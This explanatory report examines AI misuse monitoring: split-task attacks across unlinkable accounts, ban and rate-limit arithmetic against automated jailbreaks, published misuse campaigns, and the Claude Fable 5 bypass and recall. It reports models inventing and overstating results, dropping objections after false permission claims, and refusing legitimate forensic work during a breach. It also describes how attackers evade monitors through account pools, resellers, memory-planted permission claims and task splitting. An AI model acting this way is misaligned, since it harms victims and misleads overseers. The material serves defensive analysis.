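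Detection also has a limit that better reading of requests cannot remove. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) split 91 programming tasks that models refuse into 365 harmless pieces. They assembled 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces and let attackers use accounts that the company could not connect. None of the ten policies they tried, one of which was to do nothing, stopped the attacks within the study's limits on false alarms, which allowed a policy to block up to 1% of the matching honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

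The policies had no information about who would combine the answers. One policy had exact data on what every request contributed to every task, but it still had to block more than a fifth of the matching honest requests to stop all the attacks. A hypothetical monitor that also had data on which answers reached the same person stopped every attack without blocking any honest requests.

If honest users who need a particular piece keep returning through recognisable accounts, the company can be more suspicious of newcomers. An ideal monitor could then stop every attack that gets only one attempt by blocking 0.8% of the matching honest requests. If honest users also arrive through new accounts, it would have to block 17.5%. Even when honest users are recognisable, retries help attackers, because the monitor also has to keep blocking honest users who retry, which uses up its limit on blocked requests.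 With a 1% limit, attackers succeed 37% of the time when they can try each piece twice, and 92% of the time with sixteen tries.

Sun and colleagues constructed their honest traffic, so these percentages do not describe any real service, but the reasoning applies more widely. If nothing in the requests links four accounts, a monitor cannot distinguish one attacker from four curious strangers. Companies therefore need evidence from outside the requests, such as a verified identity or a payment record, or they have to make new accounts expensive.

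### What bans would change for an automated attack

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* reported that an automated attack on Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers took about 660,000 queries and $330, using accounts exempt from bans. The institute says the attack sets off many flags while it runs, and expects that repeated flags would get a standard account banned.

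The number of accounts an attacker would need is the number of queries times the share the classifier flags, divided by the number of flags that gets an account closed. If the classifier flags half the queries and the company closes an account after ten flags, each account lasts about 20 queries, so an attack of about 660,000 queries needs 33,000 accounts.

| Flags before the account closes | 10% of queries flagged | 50% of queries flagged | 90% of queries flagged |
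|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22,000 accounts | 110,000 accounts | 198,000 accounts |
| 10 | 6,600 accounts | 33,000 accounts | 59,400 accounts |
| 100 | 660 accounts | 3,300 accounts | 5,940 accounts |
| 1,000 | 66 accounts | 330 accounts | 594 accounts |

An attacker who needs 33,000 accounts could easily spend more on accounts than on queries. At one cent each, the accounts would double the cost of the attack, and at a dollar each they would multiply it by about a hundred. If each account took a person two minutes to open, opening them all would take 1,100 hours. But with a lenient limit of 1,000 flags, the attacker would need only a few hundred accounts, which a determined group could probably obtain. The company's choice of limit therefore affects the result even more than the share of queries its classifier flags.

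These numbers are based on testers who faced no bans and so had no reason to avoid flags. An attacker who lost an account after every tenth flag would try to cause fewer. The calculation also leaves out some of the defender's advantages. The company may close accounts together if they share a payment card or send similar requests, and it may update the classifier during the search, which could undo much of the attacker's progress.

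A strict limit also catches honest people. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of requests, an ordinary user reaches ten flags after about 20,000 requests, which might take years. But one of Anthropic's experimental classifiers flagged 17.9% of a set of difficult but harmless biology questions. A biologist who asked only such questions would lose their account after about 56. Companies can avoid this by having someone review the flags before a ban, or by letting old flags expire.

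If flags expire, an attacker who is willing to wait needs fewer accounts. Suppose flags expire after a month and the attacker pauses each account at nine flags. At a 50% flag rate, that allows 18 queries per account per month, so about 3,100 accounts could finish the 660,000 queries in a year. That is less than a tenth of the 33,000 accounts, but the attacker has to keep them active for a year while the company retrains its classifier, which can take less than a day once it has examples. Waiting therefore helps the attacker much less than it would if the classifier stayed the same.

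### What each control costs

According to *Beyond Training*, OpenAI sets rate limits for each organisation and each model, counting both requests and tokens, per minute and per day. At 1,000 requests a day, one account would need 660 days for the automated attack, but 95 accounts would need a week. If the company also closed accounts after about 20 queries, the attacker's accounts would never reach the rate limit. Rate limits are therefore most useful against attacks that trigger few flags. Ordinary users rarely notice them, but a business that processes a large archive may have to wait or apply for a higher limit.

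A banned attacker loses the account, any money left in it and the good record it had built up. A mistaken ban can lock an honest person out of their work, or shut down a product that a small company has built on the model. The AI provider can reduce this harm with warnings, temporary restrictions and appeals, but these need staff, and an attacker who receives a warning knows to move on to another account.

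Identity checks make new accounts harder to get, because an attacker needs stolen documents or other people's help for each new identity. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest that AI companies could build on the customer checks that banks already have to perform, and note that opening and rotating many accounts may itself look unusual. But honest users also have to hand over personal data that someone may later steal, and people who lack suitable documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous may lose access altogether.

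A vetted-access programme keeps the strictest filters for the general public and relaxes them for people whose work the company has checked, such as biologists and security firms. To get the relaxed filters, an attacker has to invent a convincing employer or take over an approved account, and a stolen approved account is more dangerous than an ordinary one. Honest specialists have to apply and wait, and independent researchers or people at little-known institutions may find it hard to prove what they do. The programme also makes monitoring of everyone else more accurate. In the earlier example, moving the 1,000 specialists into a separate group would raise the share of attackers among reviewed accounts from under 7% back to about 96%.

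All of this works much better against automated searches than against split tasks. A search that needs hundreds of thousands of queries has to use many accounts or send a lot of traffic, and a company can observe both. The split tasks that Sun and colleagues tested needed about four requests each, too few to exceed any rate limit honest users would tolerate.

### Privacy, missing records and resold access

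Monitoring across accounts means keeping records of each person's requests and comparing them with other people's. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* calls a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and warns that false flags can send harmless conversations to human reviewers. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and legal troubles, and some may stop asking if they think an employee could read the conversation. In the base-rate example, reviewers acting on the first detector alone would read about 10,000 innocent conversations to find 99 harmful ones.

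The second check in that example would cut the number of innocent conversations that people read to about 100, so escalation protects privacy as well as reviewers' time. A company can also show reviewers summaries before full text, delete unflagged conversations quickly and record who opened what. But software still has to scan every conversation. These measures will not satisfy someone who objects to any automated scanning of private conversations, and the case for monitoring then depends on how serious the harm is, which makes it much stronger for biological weapons than for offensive jokes.

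Some business customers pay for the AI company not to keep their prompts. Real-time checks still work for them, but there are no stored prompts for offline monitoring to search. The company can still keep usage records that contain no text. *Beyond Training* describes records that the major providers create for every request, which include the number of tokens, and a company could add the time and whether a classifier flagged the request. With these records, the company could close an account after ten flags, but it could not use the 30-prompt memory that Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested, or search old conversations when it learns of a new attack. It could offer the arrangement only to customers whose identity and business it has checked, or require customers to do their own monitoring.

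Resellers and cloud platforms cause a similar problem, because many people may share what looks like one account to the AI company. Ten flags could come from one attacker or from ten honest users. The company can require a reseller to use end-user identifiers like OpenAI's, and can compare the reseller's flags per thousand requests with those of similar businesses. If a dishonest reseller invents identifiers, the company's main remedy is to end the contract. Cloud platforms also keep their own records. Amazon's service, for example, combines the model provider's usage counts with its own billing data, so it may be better placed than the model's developer to notice that one customer has opened many accounts.

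An attacker can also split a task between two companies' systems, so that neither company sees the whole pattern, however good its monitoring. Companies could share information about suspicious accounts, as banks do about fraud, but users would then lose privacy across several services instead of one, and a person wrongly flagged by one company might be blocked by the others too.

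## Misuse campaigns found in live use

AI companies have found their own customers using both split tasks and large pools of accounts. The cases they publish describe real operators and victims, but rarely give the time between the first misuse and its detection. That delay matters because monitoring can't prevent harm done before the misuse is detected.

### Espionage through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code to break into organisations' computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

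The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping to test defences. Their software split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a stolen password worked, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and only the operators' software kept track of the whole attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the riskiest steps.

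This deception worked long enough for the group to launch its campaign, but Anthropic reports that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. At the campaign's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second. Speed alone would not justify a ban, because many honest businesses also send Claude automated requests. Anthropic has not disclosed which pattern led to the group's detection.

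Anthropic has not published the date of the first misuse, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the group worked undetected. After detecting the activity, Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it identified them. In its examples, Claude needed one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and two to six hours to copy a database and sort the contents. Human review added at most half an hour. An account that went unnoticed for one day of the investigation therefore had time to complete both steps twice.

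Claude's mistakes slowed the group. It often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, including passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything. These errors happened to help the victims, but a company can't count them as a safeguard because they will probably disappear as models improve.

Anthropic found signs that, before the bans, the group had given other teams its access to the breached systems, so those teams could continue without Claude. The company notified affected organisations, improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began building systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It has not said whether the same people came back.

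Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that every class of attacker the company investigated had since adopted this method, from state services to lone individuals. Free software now provides much of what the first group had to build. One Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware, then modify and rebuild the malware until those products no longer detected it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

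### Copying Claude through 24,000 accounts

In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude without permission, using more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

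| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it wanted to copy | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies | synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, metadata that led to individual researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, computer use, vision | metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
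| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, tool use | metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its product plans |

Refusal training and misuse classifiers were almost irrelevant here, because a request for careful data analysis or working code is harmless. Anthropic recognised the campaigns by their volume and repetition. Hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

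Limits on individual accounts would not have helped much either. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, less than one day's use at 1,000 requests a day. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. But it mixed several types of account, which made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Resellers like this also make bans less effective against automated jailbreak searches. A search may need tens of thousands of accounts, which few people could open themselves but an attacker could rent access to through a large reseller.

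Anthropic gives no start dates for the three campaigns. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

In response, Anthropic built tools to detect coordination between accounts and shared technical details with other laboratories and cloud providers. It also tightened its checks on educational accounts, start-ups and security research programmes, which people had exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts. A programme that gives researchers easier access also attracts people who pose as researchers, so vetted access needs continuing checks.

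According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek again in September. The period under review began before the February announcement, so the second naming does not prove that they resumed after the bans. Outsiders can't check the attributions because Anthropic has not published the metadata behind them. Independent confirmation would be valuable, since Anthropic competes with these laboratories and used the February announcement to argue for export controls on chips.

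### Influence operators who reported to their bosses

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned the accounts behind two covert influence campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Russian one "Dark Clark" and the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines". The Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America through an invented person, and its local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. The Iranian operators pitched articles to news sites under the names of seven invented journalists.

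Much of what ChatGPT did for Russian and Iranian influence operators was ordinary office work. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the Iranians used it to polish long articles, write to editors and draft internal reports. The Russians also used it for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. A safeguard that checks only the request can hardly distinguish a propagandist who wants an article polished from an honest writer who wants the same. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but the Russian operators got around the block with VPNs, which hide a user's location.

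Much of OpenAI's evidence came from reports that the Russian operators wrote with ChatGPT for an unknown superior. This was their main use of ChatGPT, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with its models. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, adds that the reports provided information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. A filter that blocked propaganda perfectly would still have let these reports through, and if it had driven the operators away, OpenAI would have learned much less. The operators had a reason to exaggerate their success to their superior, so the reports may overstate it.

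The Iranian campaign lasted at least 15 months, from its first known article in July 2025 to its latest in October 2026, the month of the announcement. The operators may not have used ChatGPT from the beginning, so OpenAI did not necessarily take that long to notice them. During the campaign, they placed or republished nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. Their social media comments attracted little attention. Some of the Russian operation's false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials, and OpenAI rated it Category 5, the first time it has given that rating to an operation it disrupted.

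Closing the accounts took away a writing tool but left the articles online. It is too early to know what these operators will do next, but others have returned after similar bans. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* covers renewed activity by an influence operation called STORM-2035. The October edition describes another returning operation, probably from Russia. It used ChatGPT to write prompts for making videos, apparently with other companies' models, so each company could see only part of the work.

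### What attackers' own logs contain

Outsiders have occasionally been able to read the conversations themselves. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex store a log of prompts on the user's computer, and some hackers accidentally exposed theirs online. Cisco's security research group, Talos, collected these logs and published its analysis in August 2026. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers mostly used closed models, whose developers can monitor use.

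Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* found that hackers mostly just claimed to have permission, and it found no sophisticated jailbreaks. The hackers said they owned the equipment or were taking part in a bug bounty or a hacking competition, and the model usually complied without proof. Some also spread risky work over several sessions. One fraudster stored the claim of permission in the agent's long-term memory, so it applied to every later session.

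The models sometimes refused, but often too late. One user with little programming knowledge asked for a tool to overload websites with traffic, supposedly to test a home network. The model built it and began to object only when the user appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. By then the basic tool was working. In another case, a model told the operator of a bulk-email scheme that the plan was close to phishing. It dropped its objection when the operator claimed that the recipients were former users of the site, although the operator's own files contradicted this.

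Refusals also led people to switch to other models. A Spanish-speaking hacker spent a long time trying to persuade one model to look for weaknesses in apps on the messaging service Telegram. The model's refusal delayed the hacker but did not protect the victims, because the hacker switched to a model without safeguards and used it to help copy a database with over 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records.

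Some refusals held. One model, when asked to test a company's systems, requested a link to the bug bounty or a written agreement. Another refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation. But the operator who made that second request got help with password attacks in other conversations by claiming to own the site or server. The model tried about 1.9 million passwords on one target, and none worked.

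These findings are compatible with the AI Security Institute's, even though its experts needed hours to find a universal jailbreak for well-defended models, because the requests differed. The Institute's testers sought help with tasks that the companies had classed as malicious. Most of the hackers asked for things that security professionals legitimately do every day, which were harmful only because the target belonged to someone else. A model cannot check who owns the target from the conversation, so resistance to clever prompts will not stop someone who gives a plausible false reason for an ordinary task.

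Cisco Talos could read only the logs that careless people had left exposed, so skilled, careful attackers are probably underrepresented. Its analysis also doesn't count the requests that models refused, so "most of the time" describes the tactics it found and is not an attack success rate. Other attackers did work hard at jailbreaking. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico*, which draws on data from the attackers' own servers, describes jailbreak attempts and repeated rewording of prompts. The attackers took about 150 gigabytes of sensitive data in a campaign against organizations linked to the Mexican government.

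### Resold and stolen access

By November 2026, access through other people's accounts had become a concern for governments too. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* about hackers using software that runs AI agents through an attack. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC attributed their lower cost largely to widely available attack software, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

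Nobody monitors an open model that attackers run on their own machines. If they buy access through a reseller instead, the AI company still receives every request and can block it in real time, but it doesn't know who sent it. A ban closes one of the reseller's accounts, and the buyer's next request goes through another. The company could disrupt the reseller more by closing all its accounts at once, but it would have to link them first.

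The NCSC also noted that the attackers were exploiting well-known weaknesses and that their tools gave them no new capability. On this evidence, AI mainly gave them speed, scale and lower cost. Organisations that fix known weaknesses quickly should therefore gain some protection however the attackers obtained their model.

A stolen AI key is harder to spot than a fraudulent account, because it belongs to a customer with a genuine history. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes hackers suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. They stole AI keys during their break-ins and used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. That is a long time for attackers who, in another case, took about three hours to get from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's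 cloud systems.

Anthropic does not say whether the hackers stopped using the key themselves or whether Anthropic or the key's owner cut them off. Identity checks could not have prevented the misuse, since the key's real owner would have passed them. A business can limit the damage by restricting where its keys work and setting alerts for unusual spending. The AI company can look for sudden changes in how a customer's key is used, such as a key for a retailer's chatbot being used to scan networks.

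### What tests had not looked for

Before release, testers usually check whether a model will do something forbidden. In the espionage and copying campaigns, individual requests mostly looked acceptable, and the harm became visible only across sessions or accounts. Monitoring also revealed facts that no test of a model can produce, such as the reseller's 20,000 accounts, how quickly MiniMax switched models, and the Russian operators' reports to their superior.

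Developers can turn some of these discoveries into tests. A red team could plant a false claim of permission in the agent's memory, split a simulated break-in across many sessions, and measure how much the agent completes before the company intervenes. Tests that always start with an empty conversation and a plainly criminal request would miss these weaknesses.

It is harder to establish what monitoring missed. The espionage group broke into several organisations before Anthropic stopped it, so monitoring failed to prevent at least those break-ins. Talos describes an attack toolkit called Hephaestus that divided its work among more than a dozen agent roles and ran several campaigns over several months. Talos found almost no sign in the logs that the models had objected, but such logs record only the models' replies. They don't show whether the model provider had flagged the traffic, or had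 banned some of the accounts and lost track of the operators.

Demanding proof for every security task would also delay people responding to an attack. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* reports that during a breach at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data, which delayed the response. It makes more sense to verify security professionals in advance, and to demand proof from other users before an agent acts on a system if there is no evidence that they own it.

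### Why the cases give no detection rate

Each company can report only the campaigns it has found, and it chooses which of those to describe. Anthropic states that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it identified. Readers can't tell from even a long series of such reports whether a company catches nearly all serious misuse or hardly any of it.

A larger sample does not solve this. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used the results to update its classifiers and probes. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 67.3% of these accounts used AI for offensive tools such as malware. If Anthropic's classifiers recognise malware more easily than other misuse, for example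 the analysis of stolen data, people who write malware will make up a larger share of banned accounts than of all abusers. A rise in bans would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean more misuse or better detection.

A lack of reported cases can also be misleading. Apart from one copying case, none of the misuse in the September report involved Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Their stronger safeguards may be the reason. But Fable 5 was released in June, so it was available for at most three of the nearly nine months the report covers, and the report cannot include attackers who avoided detection.

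Published detection times are likely to be too short for a similar reason, since reports leave out campaigns that have not yet been found. Suppose two campaigns start in January, and the company finds one after a month and the other after a year. A report in September can include only the first, so it would give an average delay of one month, although the true average is six and a half.

One way to estimate a company's detection rate is to compare its bans with logs that outsiders have found. Suppose investigators recover prompts from 50 abusive accounts, and the company finds that it had already banned ten of them. That suggests a detection rate of 20%. If the company banned 832 accounts in the same period, there would be about 4,160 abusive accounts in total. This method assumes that the investigators and the company found accounts independently. People careless enough to expose their logs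 are probably also easier for the company to catch, in which case the real detection rate is lower and the total higher.

Planted campaigns would give a more controlled measurement of detection. An outside team could use ordinary and resold accounts to run simulated attacks against its own computers, without warning the company's monitoring staff. If the company caught 15 of 20, the estimated detection rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 91%. The team would also know when each campaign began, so it could measure how long detection took and how much the attackers achieved before being caught. The result would apply only to the types of campaign the team thought to imitate.

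Random checks of unflagged accounts could reveal other types of misuse, but serious misuse is so rare that a small sample can easily miss it. If reviewers checked 10,000 such accounts and found nothing, the true share of abusive accounts could still be as high as 0.03%, or 30,000 accounts on a service with 100 million. Reviewers would do better to oversample accounts with unusual traffic, and would need strict limits on what they could read.

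Companies already hold some of the missing data. For each campaign, they could record the dates of the first harmful request, the first automatic flag, the first human review and the last ban. A long gap before the first flag would suggest weak detection, and a long gap after it, too few reviewers or too much caution about bans. If a company published the dates of a single case, attackers might learn how much time they have. It could instead publish only the median and longest delays for a year's cases, along with the number of operators known to have returned.

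## Claude Fable 5: release, bypass, withdrawal and return

In the campaigns described so far, AI companies decided for themselves when to cut someone off. But in June 2026, a US government export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 worldwide three days after its release, because researchers at Amazon had found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. The model returned on 1 July with a stricter filter. Anthropic knew of no harm from the bypass, so the dispute was about how serious a jailbreak must be to justify recalling a system.

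### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to vetted organisations. The first of these organisations were members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders of critical software. Fable 5 adds classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and work on rival frontier models. Without those classifiers, the public could use Anthropic's most capable hacking model.

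Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models indicates how much an attacker could gain from a bypass. In one test, the models received crashes from an old version of the Firefox browser and had to write an exploit, which is working code that uses a flaw to break in. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.8, previously Anthropic's most capable model for general use, succeeded in 8.8%. The models differed much less at finding flaws. Given a rough description of a known flaw, Mythos 5 reproduced it 83.8% of the time and Opus 4.8 78.1% of the time. With no hints, Mythos 5 found a way to crash 80.0% of the programs and Opus 4.8 found a way to crash 61.5%. An attacker would therefore gain a lot from a bypass that gets Fable 5 to write exploits, and less from one that only gets it to point out flaws.

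The cyber classifiers use the same two-stage design as Anthropic's latest filter against weapons misuse. When they flag a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead of Fable 5, and Anthropic tells the user. An attacker who fails still gets Opus 4.8's help, so a successful bypass adds only what Fable 5 can do beyond Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, which measures progress towards a working exploit, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs. They did so after 27 turns on average, so Fable 5 may do some preparatory work before Opus 4.8 takes over.

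Many security tasks are "dual use", meaning that they help both attackers and defenders. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups.

| Group | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water systems | block |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot find | block until the company can better limit access to known good users |
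| Low-risk dual use | finding flaws that other tools already find, scanning public systems | allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | allow, though some blocks happen by mistake |

The safety margin catches borderline requests and also makes jailbreaks harder. Suppose a classifier rates the danger of each request from 0 to 100, and harmful requests score above 70. If the company blocks everything above 70, a disguise that lowers the score by ten points gets some harmful requests through. If it blocks everything above 40, an attacker has to lower the score by at least 30 points, but the company also blocks every honest request that scores between 40 and 70.

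Anthropic accepted this drawback to release the model sooner. It reported at launch that the fallback happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, though programmers and scientists probably saw it much more often than other users. At first, Opus 4.8 answered most biology and chemistry requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

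Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, even for business customers and people who use the models through other companies' platforms. Offline monitoring can therefore cover the prompts of customers who might otherwise have paid not to have them stored. Anthropic says it uses these records only for safety, logs every time a person looks at them, and deletes them after 30 days in almost all cases.

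### The "several days" target and the tests before release

Anthropic's stated target was for the cyber classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". It did not expect them to be unbreakable, and it promised to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. The target does not specify the number of experts, their tools, or whether a narrow jailbreak would count as a failure.

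Testers tried to get the model to exploit a flaw, develop ransomware or take over a target system. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so a failure would probably be due to the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. Many testers attacked Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards, not Fable 5 itself.

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
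|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | about 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | two narrow jailbreaks, none universal |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | no jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | up to 400 turns per run | completed 5% of tasks |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | a few hours, then about two more days | single-turn jailbreak, then partial success with agents |
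| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | five days to adapt one attack, about five on another method | one Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | similar safeguards, probably on Opus 4.8 | about 20 hours | no ransomware |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | not stated | no task completed, but inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
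| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | no help with harmful single-turn requests |

The public bounty was by far the largest test, and its result looks much better than the target. If experts needed 72 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, and found them at a steady rate, as assumed for Anthropic's earlier bounties, 1,000 hours of equally good work would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of finding none. But probably few of the hours spent were as productive as an expert's, since participants averaged one attempt every 36 seconds, which suggests many quick tries.

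Anthropic lists several other limits. Participants had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The probe on Opus 4.8 was not identical to Fable 5's. The private bounty did use Fable 5, but it was short, and checks on who could take part kept the number of submissions low. It was also so difficult that Anthropic turned it into hourly paid work to keep people engaged. Both successes in the public bounty were on simpler tasks with legitimate uses, and each needed a framing specific to that task.

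The AI Security Institute's experts made faster progress. Within a few hours they had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task as an agent, but they could not get it to complete long tasks reliably. The Institute called these results interim and warned against comparing the times with those from its tests of other models, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks. It was still working on the attack when Anthropic released the model, so nobody yet knew whether the safeguards would withstand this team for several days.

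How well Fable 5's safeguards held depended heavily on the attacker. They resisted known jailbreaks well, but experts could develop new ones. The unnamed partner tried 30 public jailbreaks and got no harmful single-turn answers, while the Institute had developed a single-turn jailbreak within hours.

Trajectory Labs had the clearest success on a difficult task, getting Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in Firefox despite the added safeguards. This took five days of work, which roughly matches Anthropic's target, but the testers were only adapting an attack they had already developed against an earlier version of the safeguards. Someone starting from nothing might have needed longer.

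Anthropic's automated attacker was a version of Opus 4.7 trained not to refuse, and it could rewind the conversation whenever the classifiers blocked it. It completed 5.4% of the tasks with Fable 5 and 56.6% with Opus 4.8 under Opus 4.8's normal safeguards, according to SC Media. Some tasks were as simple as encrypting files on a remote server. The attacker could probably have done many of them alone, so a success did not necessarily mean that Fable 5 had given it a new ability. The tenfold difference is still good evidence that the new safeguards were much better at stopping attackers who split a task into pieces.

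### The order of 12 June

Claims of jailbreaks soon followed the release on 9 June. Anthropic disputed the screenshots that the hacker Pliny the Liberator posted. According to SecurityWeek, the company said that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic also reviewed recent use more widely and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain genuinely dangerous content.

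Amazon's finding had much larger consequences. Its researchers' prompts led Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. Amazon reportedly shared its findings with the Trump administration, according to RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company.

Anthropic received the government's directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether inside or outside the United States. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

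The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Stronger identity checks might have let it keep serving some customers, but would have meant asking a very large number of ordinary users for documents.

### Was the bypass dangerous?

The government's letter cited national security but gave no specific details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). RANE reports that the White House was concerned about China's access. RANE describes the jailbreak as a way of reaching Mythos 5, while Anthropic describes it as a bypass of Fable 5. Both descriptions make some sense, because the two models share weights and differ only in their safeguards.

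Officials had reasonable grounds for caution. Three days after launch, outsiders had got a model with exceptional hacking abilities to do something its safeguards should have stopped. Officials could not be sure that the technique would work only on minor flaws, and the assurance that it was harmless came from the company selling the model. A foreign intelligence service would also have the staff to develop a narrow jailbreak into a broader one. If officials took that possibility seriously, they could have seen a short suspension as a minor harm by comparison.

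Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which was essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The flaws were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic argued that if such a finding were enough for a recall, leading companies would have to stop releasing new models. It does think the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

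Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) supports this position with tests. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. The Kimi result weakens the concern about China in this case, because a Chinese model could already do what the bypass had got Fable 5 to do.

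A request to read code and repair its flaws is ordinary for people who secure software. The model must find a flaw before fixing it, and a short demonstration can confirm that the flaw is real and the repair works. Anthropic points out that the security community has long believed that finding and responsibly disclosing vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers, and that the US government has taken the same position. However, an attacker can make the same request about someone else's code, and the hackers' logs that Cisco Talos collected contained many plausible claims to own the target.

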